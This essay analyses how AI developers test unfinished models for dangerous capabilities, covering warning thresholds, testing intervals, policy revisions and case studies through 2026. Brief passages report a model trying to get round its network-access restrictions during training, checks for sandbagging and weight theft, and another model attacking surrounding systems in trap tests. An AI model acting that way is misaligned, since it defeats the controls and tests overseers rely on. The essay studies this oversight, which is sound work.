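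Anthropic's 2023 policy also included an unusually detailed plan for what the company would do after a warning. If the stronger security was ready, the company would turn it on and continue training. Otherwise it would pause and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, the company would write a better test before resuming. If the model was in fact close to the danger threshold, training would stay paused until the security was in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights, and its senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

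### How far below danger to set the warning

The buffer is the distance between the two thresholds. It has to cover any capability the model could gain between tests, plus any error in the tests.

Suppose a company scores hacking ability from 0 to 100 and has found that the score rises 20 points with each tenfold increase in effective compute. It tests after every fourfold increase, so between tests the score can rise by

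20 × log10(4) = 12 points

The company considers a score of 60 dangerous, and it thinks its tests may understate a model's ability by up to 5 points. The worst case is a model that just misses the warning, so that nobody reacts, and then goes on improving until the next test. To keep that model from passing 60, the company needs

warning threshold ≤ 60 − 12 − 5 = 43

A model that scores 42 may really be at 47, and it may reach 59 by the next test. If the warning threshold were 50, a model that scored 49 would not trigger it and could reach 66 before the next test.

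A shorter interval between tests allows a higher warning threshold, which means fewer false alarms, but it requires more tests. The last column of this table is for a training run that uses ten times as much computation as the last model the company tested, with no change in algorithms.

| Test after every | Rise between tests | Highest safe warning | When tests fall due during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
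| Twofold increase | 6 points | 49 | 20, 40 and 80 per cent of the way through |
| Fourfold increase | 12 points | 43 | 40 per cent of the way through |
| Sixfold increase | 16 points | 39 | 60 per cent of the way through |

Testing at every fourfold increase in computation produces only one test before this run ends, at four times the old model's computation. The next would come at 16 times, but the run stops at ten.

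Testing also takes time, and the model keeps improving during it unless the company pauses the run. Anthropic allowed for this by testing at fourfold intervals but aiming for a sixfold buffer. If the run in the table lasts 120 days at a steady pace, it reaches four times the old computation on day 48 and six times on day 72, so the testers have 24 days. A later version of the policy, which no longer promised a sixfold buffer, said testing should ideally finish within about a month. Thirty days of testing would end on day 78, at 6.5 times the old computation.

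### What a jump does to the buffer

The calculation depends on the rate of 20 points per tenfold increase in computation, which comes from earlier models. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 8 to 80 per cent as computation increased about 13.5-fold, which is less than two fourfold intervals. That averages 64 points per tenfold increase, more than three times the rate in the example.

If the company's hacking score behaves the same way and rises evenly, it goes up 38 points between tests. A model that scores 42 at one test, just below the warning, scores 80 at the next. With luckier timing, a model that scores 8 at one test scores 46 at the next, which is above the warning but still below the danger threshold. But if most of the rise happens within one interval, the model scores 8 at one test and 80 at the next.

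A company could set the warning at 17 and be safe against the even rise, but only if it knew the rate in advance. It would learn the rate only from the jump itself, and a warning that low would go off for many harmless models. Testing after every twofold increase would shorten the time the ability went unnoticed, but would not guarantee a warning before it appeared. The buffer therefore protects against steady improvement and the kind of acceleration that someone has already measured. For anything faster, the company needs a different score that starts to climb before the dangerous ability appears, such as one with partial credit.

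Anthropic admitted in the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer (Anthropic, 2026). It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time, but added that numerical predictions might become necessary later. Assuming smooth improvement is reasonable for a company whose recent models have improved that way, but it contradicts the first premise of the 2023 argument.

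### From fixed multiples to reports

The three companies in the table above announced their numerical intervals within eight months. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to test "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training". It would also test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. That December, OpenAI promised to test "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with an interval of a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress.

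All three have since given up their fixed multiples. Anthropic did so in stages. In October 2024 it kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the three-month interval to six months, and it dropped the sixfold buffer and the 1 per cent rule for elicitation. It explained that the science of testing was too immature to determine exactly how large a buffer should be.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the last version with a computing trigger. It required a full assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last model to be fully assessed. A model qualified if its performance on automated tests in risky fields had improved by "4x or more in Effective Compute", or if "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" had accumulated. The officer in charge could also order an assessment at any time, or limit further training to less than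 a fourfold increase if a model was just below a threshold.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a complete rewrite from February 2026, replaced these triggers with a publication schedule: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." These reports discuss the models' abilities, their safeguards and the remaining danger. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), covers every model the company has released, as well as models used internally that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones. If Anthropic finds between reports that it is using such a model internally, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

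These rules don't cover a checkpoint that nobody has put into use, however much computation went into training it. Anthropic may well keep testing checkpoints, and it has promised to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. But it no longer commits to testing after a given amount of training, so outsiders have no schedule they can use to tell whether it has missed a test.

The commitment to pause changed too. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy required the company to stop development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Anthropic now commits to delay only for models that could largely automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model or strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong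 safety measures. It says that it would strongly consider a pause in other cases. It argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. That may be true, but it bears only on pausing. A company could keep testing at every fourfold increase without promising to stop if the result was bad, and the results would still be useful to its own security staff and to governments.

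The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties assessments mainly to planned deployments that might cross a threshold, and has no rule about doublings of computation. OpenAI began revising it again after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a check during training as well, with structured safety documentation required "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to the public. These checks are tied to decisions rather than to multiples of computation. That suits a company whose models now improve largely through reinforcement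 learning, but a model could improve a lot during a long run between two decisions.

| Company | First interval | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold increase, or three months (2023) | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analysis when a significantly riskier model goes into use (2026) |
| OpenAI | Twofold increase (2023) | Assessment before deployment (2025), with reviews between stages (2026) |
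| Google DeepMind | Sixfold increase, or three months of fine-tuning (2024) | Regular tests of its strongest models, with no fixed multiple (2025) |

Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision did keep the idea of a buffer. It defines an "alert threshold" as a test result indicating that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. This is the same idea as the warning threshold in the worked example, but the revision gives no numbers for it.

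European rules also leave the interval to the company. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet the Act's requirements for such models. Signatories decide in advance what will trigger lighter tests, such as automated ones, throughout the model's life. The triggers can be based on time, training computation, stage of development or user access, among other things. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the European market and keep monitoring it afterwards. For their most capable models, they must generally also update their report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months. A company could comply with a twofold interval or a much longer one if it could justify the choice.

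### Testing a model that isn't finished

A checkpoint from the middle of pre-training has had no post-training, so it may score low simply because it doesn't follow instructions. To address this, Anthropic briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it. By 2025, a full assessment required a model trained at least to follow instructions, use tools and not refuse requests.

A short round of post-training raises a model's score less than the full version will, so testers have to estimate the difference. Suppose full post-training added 15 points to the score of the company's previous model and the short version added only 6. The testers could then add 9 points to every checkpoint's score. A checkpoint that scored 36 would count as 45, which is above the warning threshold of 43. This correction is accurate only if the gap is the same for the new model. If the company has improved its post-training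 since then, 9 points will be too few.

Anthropic recognised in 2023 that ability might not grow in step with computation midway through a training run. It suggested adjusting the tasks' difficulty for unfinished models, and said that for more dangerous models it might put checkpoints through full post-training. That would give a much better estimate, but it would take longer and create a more dangerous model earlier.

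Post-training complicates the testing interval as well as the score, because it can add a great deal of ability with very little computation, as Davidson and colleagues found. Suppose a technique uses 1 per cent of the computation of the original training and helps as much as a fivefold increase in computation would. In the worked example, it adds 14 points, more than a whole fourfold interval allows, but it barely changes the FLOP count, so a trigger based on FLOP alone would not go off. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, makes the same criticism of laws that identify risky models by their training computation, which may miss improvements that come from reasoning instead of bigger pre-training runs.

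Effective compute is supposed to correct for this by measuring how much the model has improved and converting that into computation. But the correction depends on what the company measures. In 2023 Anthropic proposed using the model's loss on a set of test text. Loss is an average, so a new dangerous ability may barely change it. In 2025 the company planned to use a weighted mixture of data from fields related to its thresholds, such as coding and science. That is better, but an ability outside those fields could still grow without bringing the next test forward. The company had no measure for fine-tuning and better prompting, so it counted those in months.

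### Frequent tests or thorough ones

Anthropic found that a three-month interval was too short for tests of the quality it wanted. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late and had used the extra time to improve its elicitation. Even so, some tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company said the short interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over testing well and developing better methods.

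Testing less often but more carefully could be a sensible trade, because a smaller testing error needs a smaller buffer. In the worked example, if rushed testers understate a model's ability by up to 15 points instead of 5, the warning threshold has to fall from 43 to 33. Careful testers could use the same threshold of 33 and wait for a twelvefold increase before testing again. So a poor test every fourfold increase offers no more protection than a good one every twelvefold increase, as long as ability rises steadily. If ability jumps, frequent tests are better, provided they can bring it out at all.

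Shevlane and colleagues anticipated some of this pressure and suggested that standards or regulation could set a minimum length for testing before release. This has no easy equivalent during training, because every extra week of testing either delays the run or lets the model train further before the results arrive.

One way to have both is to constantly run tests that need few resources and use the results to decide when to run more intensive ones. Another is to monitor the model between tests. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the system. Automatic classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which review the whole sequence of events. The company aims to raise an alert within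 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system covers all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and adds about 20 per cent to the computation being monitored.

Half an hour is far shorter than any interval the companies promised for tests of ability. But monitoring detects only what a model tries to do while it works. If nothing in its training gives the model a reason to design a pathogen, monitoring will show no sign that it could.

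### Trials with people

A computer can give a checkpoint thousands of hacking exercises and mark the results automatically. The risk from biological weapons is harder to test, because it depends on what a person could do with the model's advice. The most direct test is to give some people the model and others only the internet, then compare how they do.

OpenAI ran a trial of this kind and published it in January 2024 as *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned people within each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants wrote answers to tasks covering the stages of creating a biological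 threat, from the first idea to release, and graders marked the answers out of 10.

Experts who had GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts who did not. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. None of these results was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement. With about 25 people in each arm, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size. It also tested only whether people could find and write down information, not whether they could carry out the work in a laboratory.

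*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports on a later trial that did test this. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with AI models or with the internet only. The five tasks together represented reverse genetics, a technique for producing a virus from a copy of its genetic material. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

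Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, but even this fell just short of statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task (range 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also seemed to get further through the tasks they failed.

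This is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. So few people completed the sequence that the researchers would probably not have detected even a doubling of the success rate. By a standard calculation, they would have needed about 320 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory training, who gained the most in OpenAI's study.

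Neither kind of trial fits easily into a training schedule. A company could perhaps repeat OpenAI's written study on a checkpoint if it had the participants and graders waiting. But it would have to give dozens of outsiders access to an unreleased model with its refusals removed, which would add to the risks of theft and misuse that the testing is meant to reduce. The laboratory trial would take too long. The work lasted most of a summer, and the results appeared about six months later. In the 120-day run above, a trial that began with the first test on day 48 would probably still be going when training ended.

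Companies can instead use these trials between runs to work out what their automated scores mean. Suppose a model that scores 50 on an automated virology test turns out to give novices almost no help in the laboratory. The company then has a reason to set its danger threshold above 50, and it can run the automated test on every checkpoint of the next model. The trial can't show how far above 50 the threshold should be, because nobody in it used a stronger model. Once scores rise past the range the trials have covered, the company has to pay for another trial or guess where the threshold should be.

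## What the tests warned of, 2024 to 2026

By mid-2025, two companies could no longer confidently rule out that their newest models had crossed a biological danger threshold. Both added safeguards despite this uncertainty. In 2026, tests of hacking ability produced firmer warnings, and two developers restricted access to a model as a result.

These cases are the best evidence on the fourth premise, that tests at intervals can reveal a dangerous ability early enough for the developer to act. A warning on launch day only weakly supports this premise, because one test of the finished model could have produced the same warning. The strength of each case depends on which version the testers examined, whether they had a result before training ended and before the company's staff began using the model widely, and whether the company then did anything differently.

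| Model | Concern | Version tested | Warning during training? | Before wide internal use? | Before general release? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro and Ultra (2023) | None serious | Both models | No warning | No warning | No warning | Nothing to act on |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Hacking | Several, up to that of 17 June | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | More frequent tests, faster work on safeguards |
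| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Biological and similar weapons | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Stronger security and safeguards against misuse |
| ChatGPT agent (2025) | Biological weapons | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Refusals, expert review of suspicious requests |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Hacking | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Monitoring, with risky requests sent to a weaker model |
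| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | General ability, then hacking | Early snapshots and final model | Yes, of general ability | Yes, of general ability | Yes | A review before internal use, then release to selected partners only |
| GPT-6 Astra (August to September 2026) | Hacking | An unfinished version | Yes, during development | No | Yes | Some internal work paused, release delayed, hacking ability restricted |

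"Unclear" means that the company's explanation of its decision leaves the point open. Checkpoints of that model may still have been tested. The public record is thin even for the last two models. OpenAI has not said which checkpoint of Astra it tested in August. Anthropic reports only the best score across several snapshots for its biological tests of Mythos Preview, so outsiders can't see how the ability grew.

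The Google models at the top of the table are a useful baseline. *Gemini* (2023) describes tests of hacking, persuasion, self-proliferation and awareness of surroundings, and Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) expands on them. The hacking tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models could solve entry-level exercises but struggled when they had to explore and plan. They did not come close to succeeding on most of the self-proliferation tasks. Testers could be fairly confident that the models were harmless because the models failed by such a wide margin.

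By July 2025 the margin below Google's danger thresholds had narrowed. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was still below all of them but had improved markedly at hacking. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards, and no model crossed the hacking threshold in the additional tests. This is close to how a warning threshold is supposed to work. The response took little effort and would have been reasonable even if the next model had been no better.

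### Safeguards without a finding

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard. The standard was meant to protect the model's weights from sophisticated criminals who lacked a government's resources, whereas the earlier standard protected them from opportunistic thieves. It also added stronger measures against misuse. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these protections.

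A reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that has reached a level differs from one that the company treats as if it had. Both models get the same safeguards, but the evidence is different. Anthropic's policy at the time required the stronger standard if a model had crossed a threshold or if the company could not yet say that the model was far enough below it.

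Suppose the danger threshold is a score of 60 and the tests may be wrong by 15 points in either direction. A company that waits for proof of danger will add safeguards only when a model scores above 75, while one that demands proof of safety will add them at 45. A model that scores between 45 and 75 gets safeguards only from the second company, and its rating is precautionary. If the tests were accurate to within 5 points, this precautionary zone would shrink to between 55 and 65. A model can therefore be in the zone because it has improved or because the tests are imprecise.

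Anthropic began preparing the stronger standard before Opus 4, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Its most recent model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the standard, but the company expected that a model in the near future might. Because it started early, Anthropic had the protection ready when Opus 4 launched.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. A model met the company's threshold for "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated it as High. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The system refused requests that might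 be aimed at making a biological weapon and flagged suspicious ones for experts to review.

In *Risky Business*, the biosecurity staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, praised this caution. *ChatGPT Agent*, a less admiring post on the AI Lab Watch blog, pointed out that the new system performed much like earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests. If so, the higher rating did not come from a jump in scores. OpenAI may have become less willing to trust a borderline result, or it may have worried about what the same ability could do with a web browser and a computer. Both would be sensible reasons to add safeguards, but they would not mean that testers had caught a new ability as it arrived.

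The precaution may also have been unnecessary. The later laboratory trial of models from mid-2025 found no clear benefit to novices, though it was too small to rule one out. Nobody has had to settle the question, because OpenAI kept the rating. It treated the main reasoning model in GPT-5 as High "similarly to ChatGPT agent", and by early 2026 it was routinely applying the rating to its recent models. Because the rating is repeated for every model, it reveals little about any one of them except that it is not clearly weaker than the last.

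### Warnings passed from one release to the next

Tests of OpenAI's coding models produced a longer series of warnings about hacking. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was very capable but below the High threshold, and predicted that models would cross that threshold "in the near future". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* reported that the next model in the series had much stronger hacking skills but was still below High. GPT-5.3-Codex followed in February 2026, and OpenAI treated it as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

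OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automatic monitors also look for suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less able to carry them out. This is a modest change for most customers, and the company could make it without delaying the product for months.

OpenAI described the rating as a precaution in its documents, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that this was the first model that "hits 'high'", as Fortune (2026) reported. Testers had found a dangerous ability if Altman was right, but had only failed to rule one out if the documents were right. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's earlier prediction came true without knowing which account is correct.

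In this series, each released model served as a test for the next. That works when a company releases models every few months and each is only somewhat better than the last. OpenAI named the ability, the threshold and the rough date in advance, so the ability was not unexpected in the sense of the first premise. But the steps between models can be larger, and then the previous release is a poor guide.

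### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says that early signs during training suggested that the model had very strong general abilities. Anthropic had usually let its staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested that a snapshot was ready. In early 2026, it instead kept this model away from its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a small group ran about a dozen quick assessments. The group gave the model a week's worth of real requests from staff, checked whether it was deliberately doing badly on danger tests, and tried to persuade it to steal its own weights.

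The review found no sign that the model had coherent harmful goals, and wide internal use began on 24 February. But it missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only later, when staff used the model under monitoring. Anthropic says this was because the worst actions were rare and tended to come in very long sessions, which were hard to imitate with its automated tester. It also says that a small group could not try as many kinds of work as the whole company would, and that a 24-hour deadline encouraged the group to look for blatant failures. The company plans to repeat the review for future models, with rehearsals beforehand.

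The warning came during training and changed a decision before wide internal use, which is what Shevlane and colleagues had hoped for in 2023. But it warned that the model would be good at many things, not at hacking in particular, and the follow-up test mainly covered its behaviour. Anthropic does not say when it first recognised the hacking ability.

It also monitored the training itself, using a tool that summarised several hundred thousand transcripts for researchers to check. The model tried to get round restrictions on its network access in about 0.05 per cent of training episodes, and succeeded in about 0.01 per cent. At those rates, a million episodes would contain about 500 attempts and 100 successes.

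By the time Anthropic assessed the model's hacking skills for the system card, most of the available tests were too easy. The model solved all 35 exercises that the company ran from Cybench, a public set, in all ten attempts. It reproduced 83 per cent of the known flaws in another benchmark, CyberGym, compared with 67 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer learn much from exercises like Cybench's, and relied more on attacks against real software.

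One of these tests used the web browser Firefox, with some of its defences removed. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so far more often, but nearly all its successes used the same two flaws. The testers therefore ran the exercise again without those two, and Mythos Preview still did better than its predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 unexpectedly scored higher on the second version. It had apparently been picking out the two best flaws and failing to exploit them, and it explored the others once those were gone.

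After seeing the test results, Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public. It gave access to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before others had a similar model. According to a footnote in the system card, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model from the public.

#### Whether Anthropic trained it to hack

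According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and its security skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently. If that is right, the ability was "emergent" in one of the term's four senses, that of being untrained. It was not wholly unpredicted, because a model that gets better at understanding programs will probably get better at seeing how they break, and Opus 4.6 had already shown some of this ability.

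The size of the improvement in hacking was harder to foresee. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, the version of Mythos that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a range of 3 to 13 months. A company that had planned its safeguards around the trend would have expected this level of ability, but months later.

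The same analysis warns that tests of an unfinished model can underestimate later versions. Some of the benchmark results came from an early checkpoint, which was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The April version was much stronger, so people who had seen only the earlier results reasonably thought Anthropic was exaggerating.

#### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The most useful outside evidence comes from the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The British institute built a simulation called The Last Ones, in which an attacker starts with a foothold in a company's network and has to take control of all of it. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

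With only ten attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, by a standard calculation. This uncertainty hardly matters to an attacker who can easily keep trying.

The number of steps completed is more revealing. Mythos Preview completed 22 on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, completed 16, which is half of the steps, even though no model before Mythos Preview had finished the attack. Partial credit therefore gave some warning before any model succeeded.

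The AI Security Institute also ran capture-the-flag exercises. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. The institute cautioned that nobody was defending the simulated network and that the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms in a real one. The results show that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but not that it could break into a well-defended one, such as a well-run bank's.

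#### The benchmarks that arrived late

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic researchers, reports that when the company announced Mythos Preview, no public benchmark was hard enough to measure the model's skill at developing attacks. Two that were hard enough appeared within weeks. One of them, ExploitBench, divides an attack on V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs in web pages, into 16 abilities that a computer can check. The highest is running any code the attacker likes. Mythos Preview reached it for 21 of 41 flaws. No other model reached it with the same set-up, though one did so twice with its developer's private tools.

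ExploitGym, the test that later led to the Hugging Face break-in, gave a similar result. Given two hours per task, Mythos Preview completed 157 of the 898 tasks in the intended way, and Opus 4.6 completed 15.

On ExploitBench, models from Opus 4.6 onwards had begun to make progress on the intermediate abilities. If the benchmark had existed in February, testers could have seen this partial progress before Mythos Preview was finished.

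The unusual restriction lasted about two months. In June, Anthropic released a more capable model, which it split into two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of what the model could do. Fable's safeguards block risky security work, including some with legitimate uses. By September, Anthropic had adjusted its limits to let the next version of Fable search for flaws in source code.

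### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI warned about Astra while it was still developing the model. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says that tests over the previous few days had shown large advances in coding and hacking. The night before, the company had concluded that it could not rule out its highest danger level, "Critical". A model is Critical in hacking if, with no human help beyond a goal, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets.

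The company paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring every use in which the model acted on its own, including training and testing. There was internal work to pause, so staff must have started using the model, at least on a limited scale, before the warning came, and the warning protected the later stages of development better than the earlier ones.

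Over the next 25 days OpenAI collected more evidence, which it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a similar test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while doing it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by security experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

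On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. Two days later it released Astra to customers, as its *Safety overview* (2026) announced, but at first only a small group of testers could use the most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, and the model refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to get past its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

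The tests were only part of the reason for that summer's two-week pause in training, which also followed the break-in at Hugging Face. They more clearly led to the halt in non-compliant internal work, the delays to parts of Astra's development and release, and the limits on who could use its hacking capabilities.

Astra's good conduct was part of OpenAI's case for releasing it. The company set traps based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its conduct, not a new ability. That decision is evidence that tests can stop a release, but not evidence of whether they can catch an unexpected ability in time.

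### Two readings of "cannot rule out"

OpenAI's phrase from August, which it had also used about GPT-5.3-Codex, could mean that the tests were working. On this reading, a model's score has reached the range where danger is possible, and the testers have noticed before the danger is certain, so the company has time to prepare. If OpenAI had required proof before acting, it would have had 25 fewer days of precautions for Astra.

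The phrase could also mean that the tests had become too easy to measure a model's ability. Suppose the hardest task on a hacking test corresponds to an ability of 40, the danger threshold is 60, and a model gets full marks. Its true ability might be 41 or 95. The company cannot rule out danger, but it would have to say the same about every later model that got full marks, however weak or strong.

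Both readings are often true, because tests become too easy as models improve. To tell them apart, developers have to give the model a harder test. OpenAI did so with Astra, and within a month the new tests had replaced its doubt with a definite finding, so the August statement looks like a timely warning. The developers of Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent had no comparable finding when they announced the precautions, and in its documents on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI went no further than "cannot rule out". The ratings of these three models are consistent with either reading.

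Anthropic's automated tests of whether a model could automate AI research had once been able to show that a model was well short of the company's threshold. They could not show this for Mythos Preview, which, like the models just before it, beat the human standard on every task. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, relying mainly on its experience of using the model every day. It said that it had less confidence in this conclusion than for any previous model.

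Some of the other evidence was rather informal. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 per cent chance of being able to after three months' work on its tools. When outside testers gave it an unpublished research problem, it rediscovered four of the five key ideas, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers also found that it judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. Its frequent factual errors in long tasks also support Anthropic's judgement.

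In biology, Opus 4 was given stronger safeguards because tests could not show that it was below the threshold. When tests could not show that Mythos Preview was below the threshold for AI research, senior staff decided that it was below it anyway. Their judgement may well have been correct, but a rule that safeguards apply unless a model is shown to be safe offers little protection if the developer can switch to less demanding evidence when its tests are inconclusive.

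Harder tests will also become too easy. The AI Security Institute expects that simulated networks without defenders will no longer distinguish between the best models, and plans to add active monitoring and a response to intrusions. Testers have to keep harder tests in reserve, because if they start building one only after a model has beaten the last, the company won't know the limits of the model's abilities until the new test is ready.

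### Developers as their own examiners

In nearly all these cases, the company that stood to profit from the model chose the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided what the results meant. For instance, OpenAI's Critical level refers to "many" well-defended systems, but the examples it published were one browser and one operating system, though it may have had others. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI applied its definition strictly, or whether another company would have given the same model a lower rating. The AI Lab Watch post makes a related complaint that OpenAI's security standard is so vague that nobody outside the company could disprove a claim to have met it.

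The public also hears more about successes than misses, because a company can't announce a danger it has overlooked. The table above therefore can't be used to work out how often tests succeed, since it leaves out any dangerous abilities that tests missed and nobody has yet discovered. Some near misses have become public. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the failure of its 24-hour review, and admitted that late in its assessment of Mythos Preview it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. It deserves credit for that, but it had already decided to restrict the model, so the admission did it less harm than it might have.

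Commercial pressure can push a rating in either direction. A company that rates a model as dangerous may have to delay it, and OpenAI released Astra only two days after giving it the highest rating. But calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how capable it is. Sceptics said that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger of its model, and noted that GPT-5.5 appeared to be about as good at hacking and had caused no catastrophe when OpenAI released it.

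Epoch AI found this complaint partly justified. Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at turning a known flaw into a working attack, but it was less clear that it was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations in May was 262 per cent above the 2025 level. However, Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the tools the project already used.

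Outside testers have at least confirmed the part of the claim that mattered most for the decision, so the evidence doesn't depend on a company's word that its model is dangerous. The British institute ran its own network attack and hacking exercises. Anthropic ran the Claude models on ExploitBench itself, but the academics who built the benchmark checked the results and transcripts. Epoch AI based its conclusion on many benchmarks, though several of the scores came from the developers.

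The decisions are harder to dismiss as publicity than the ratings are. Anthropic kept its best model off the general market for two months, although its own policy would have allowed the sale. OpenAI stopped some of its staff from working with Astra while its competitors carried on. A company interested only in publicity could have announced the danger without giving up sales or slowing its own work.

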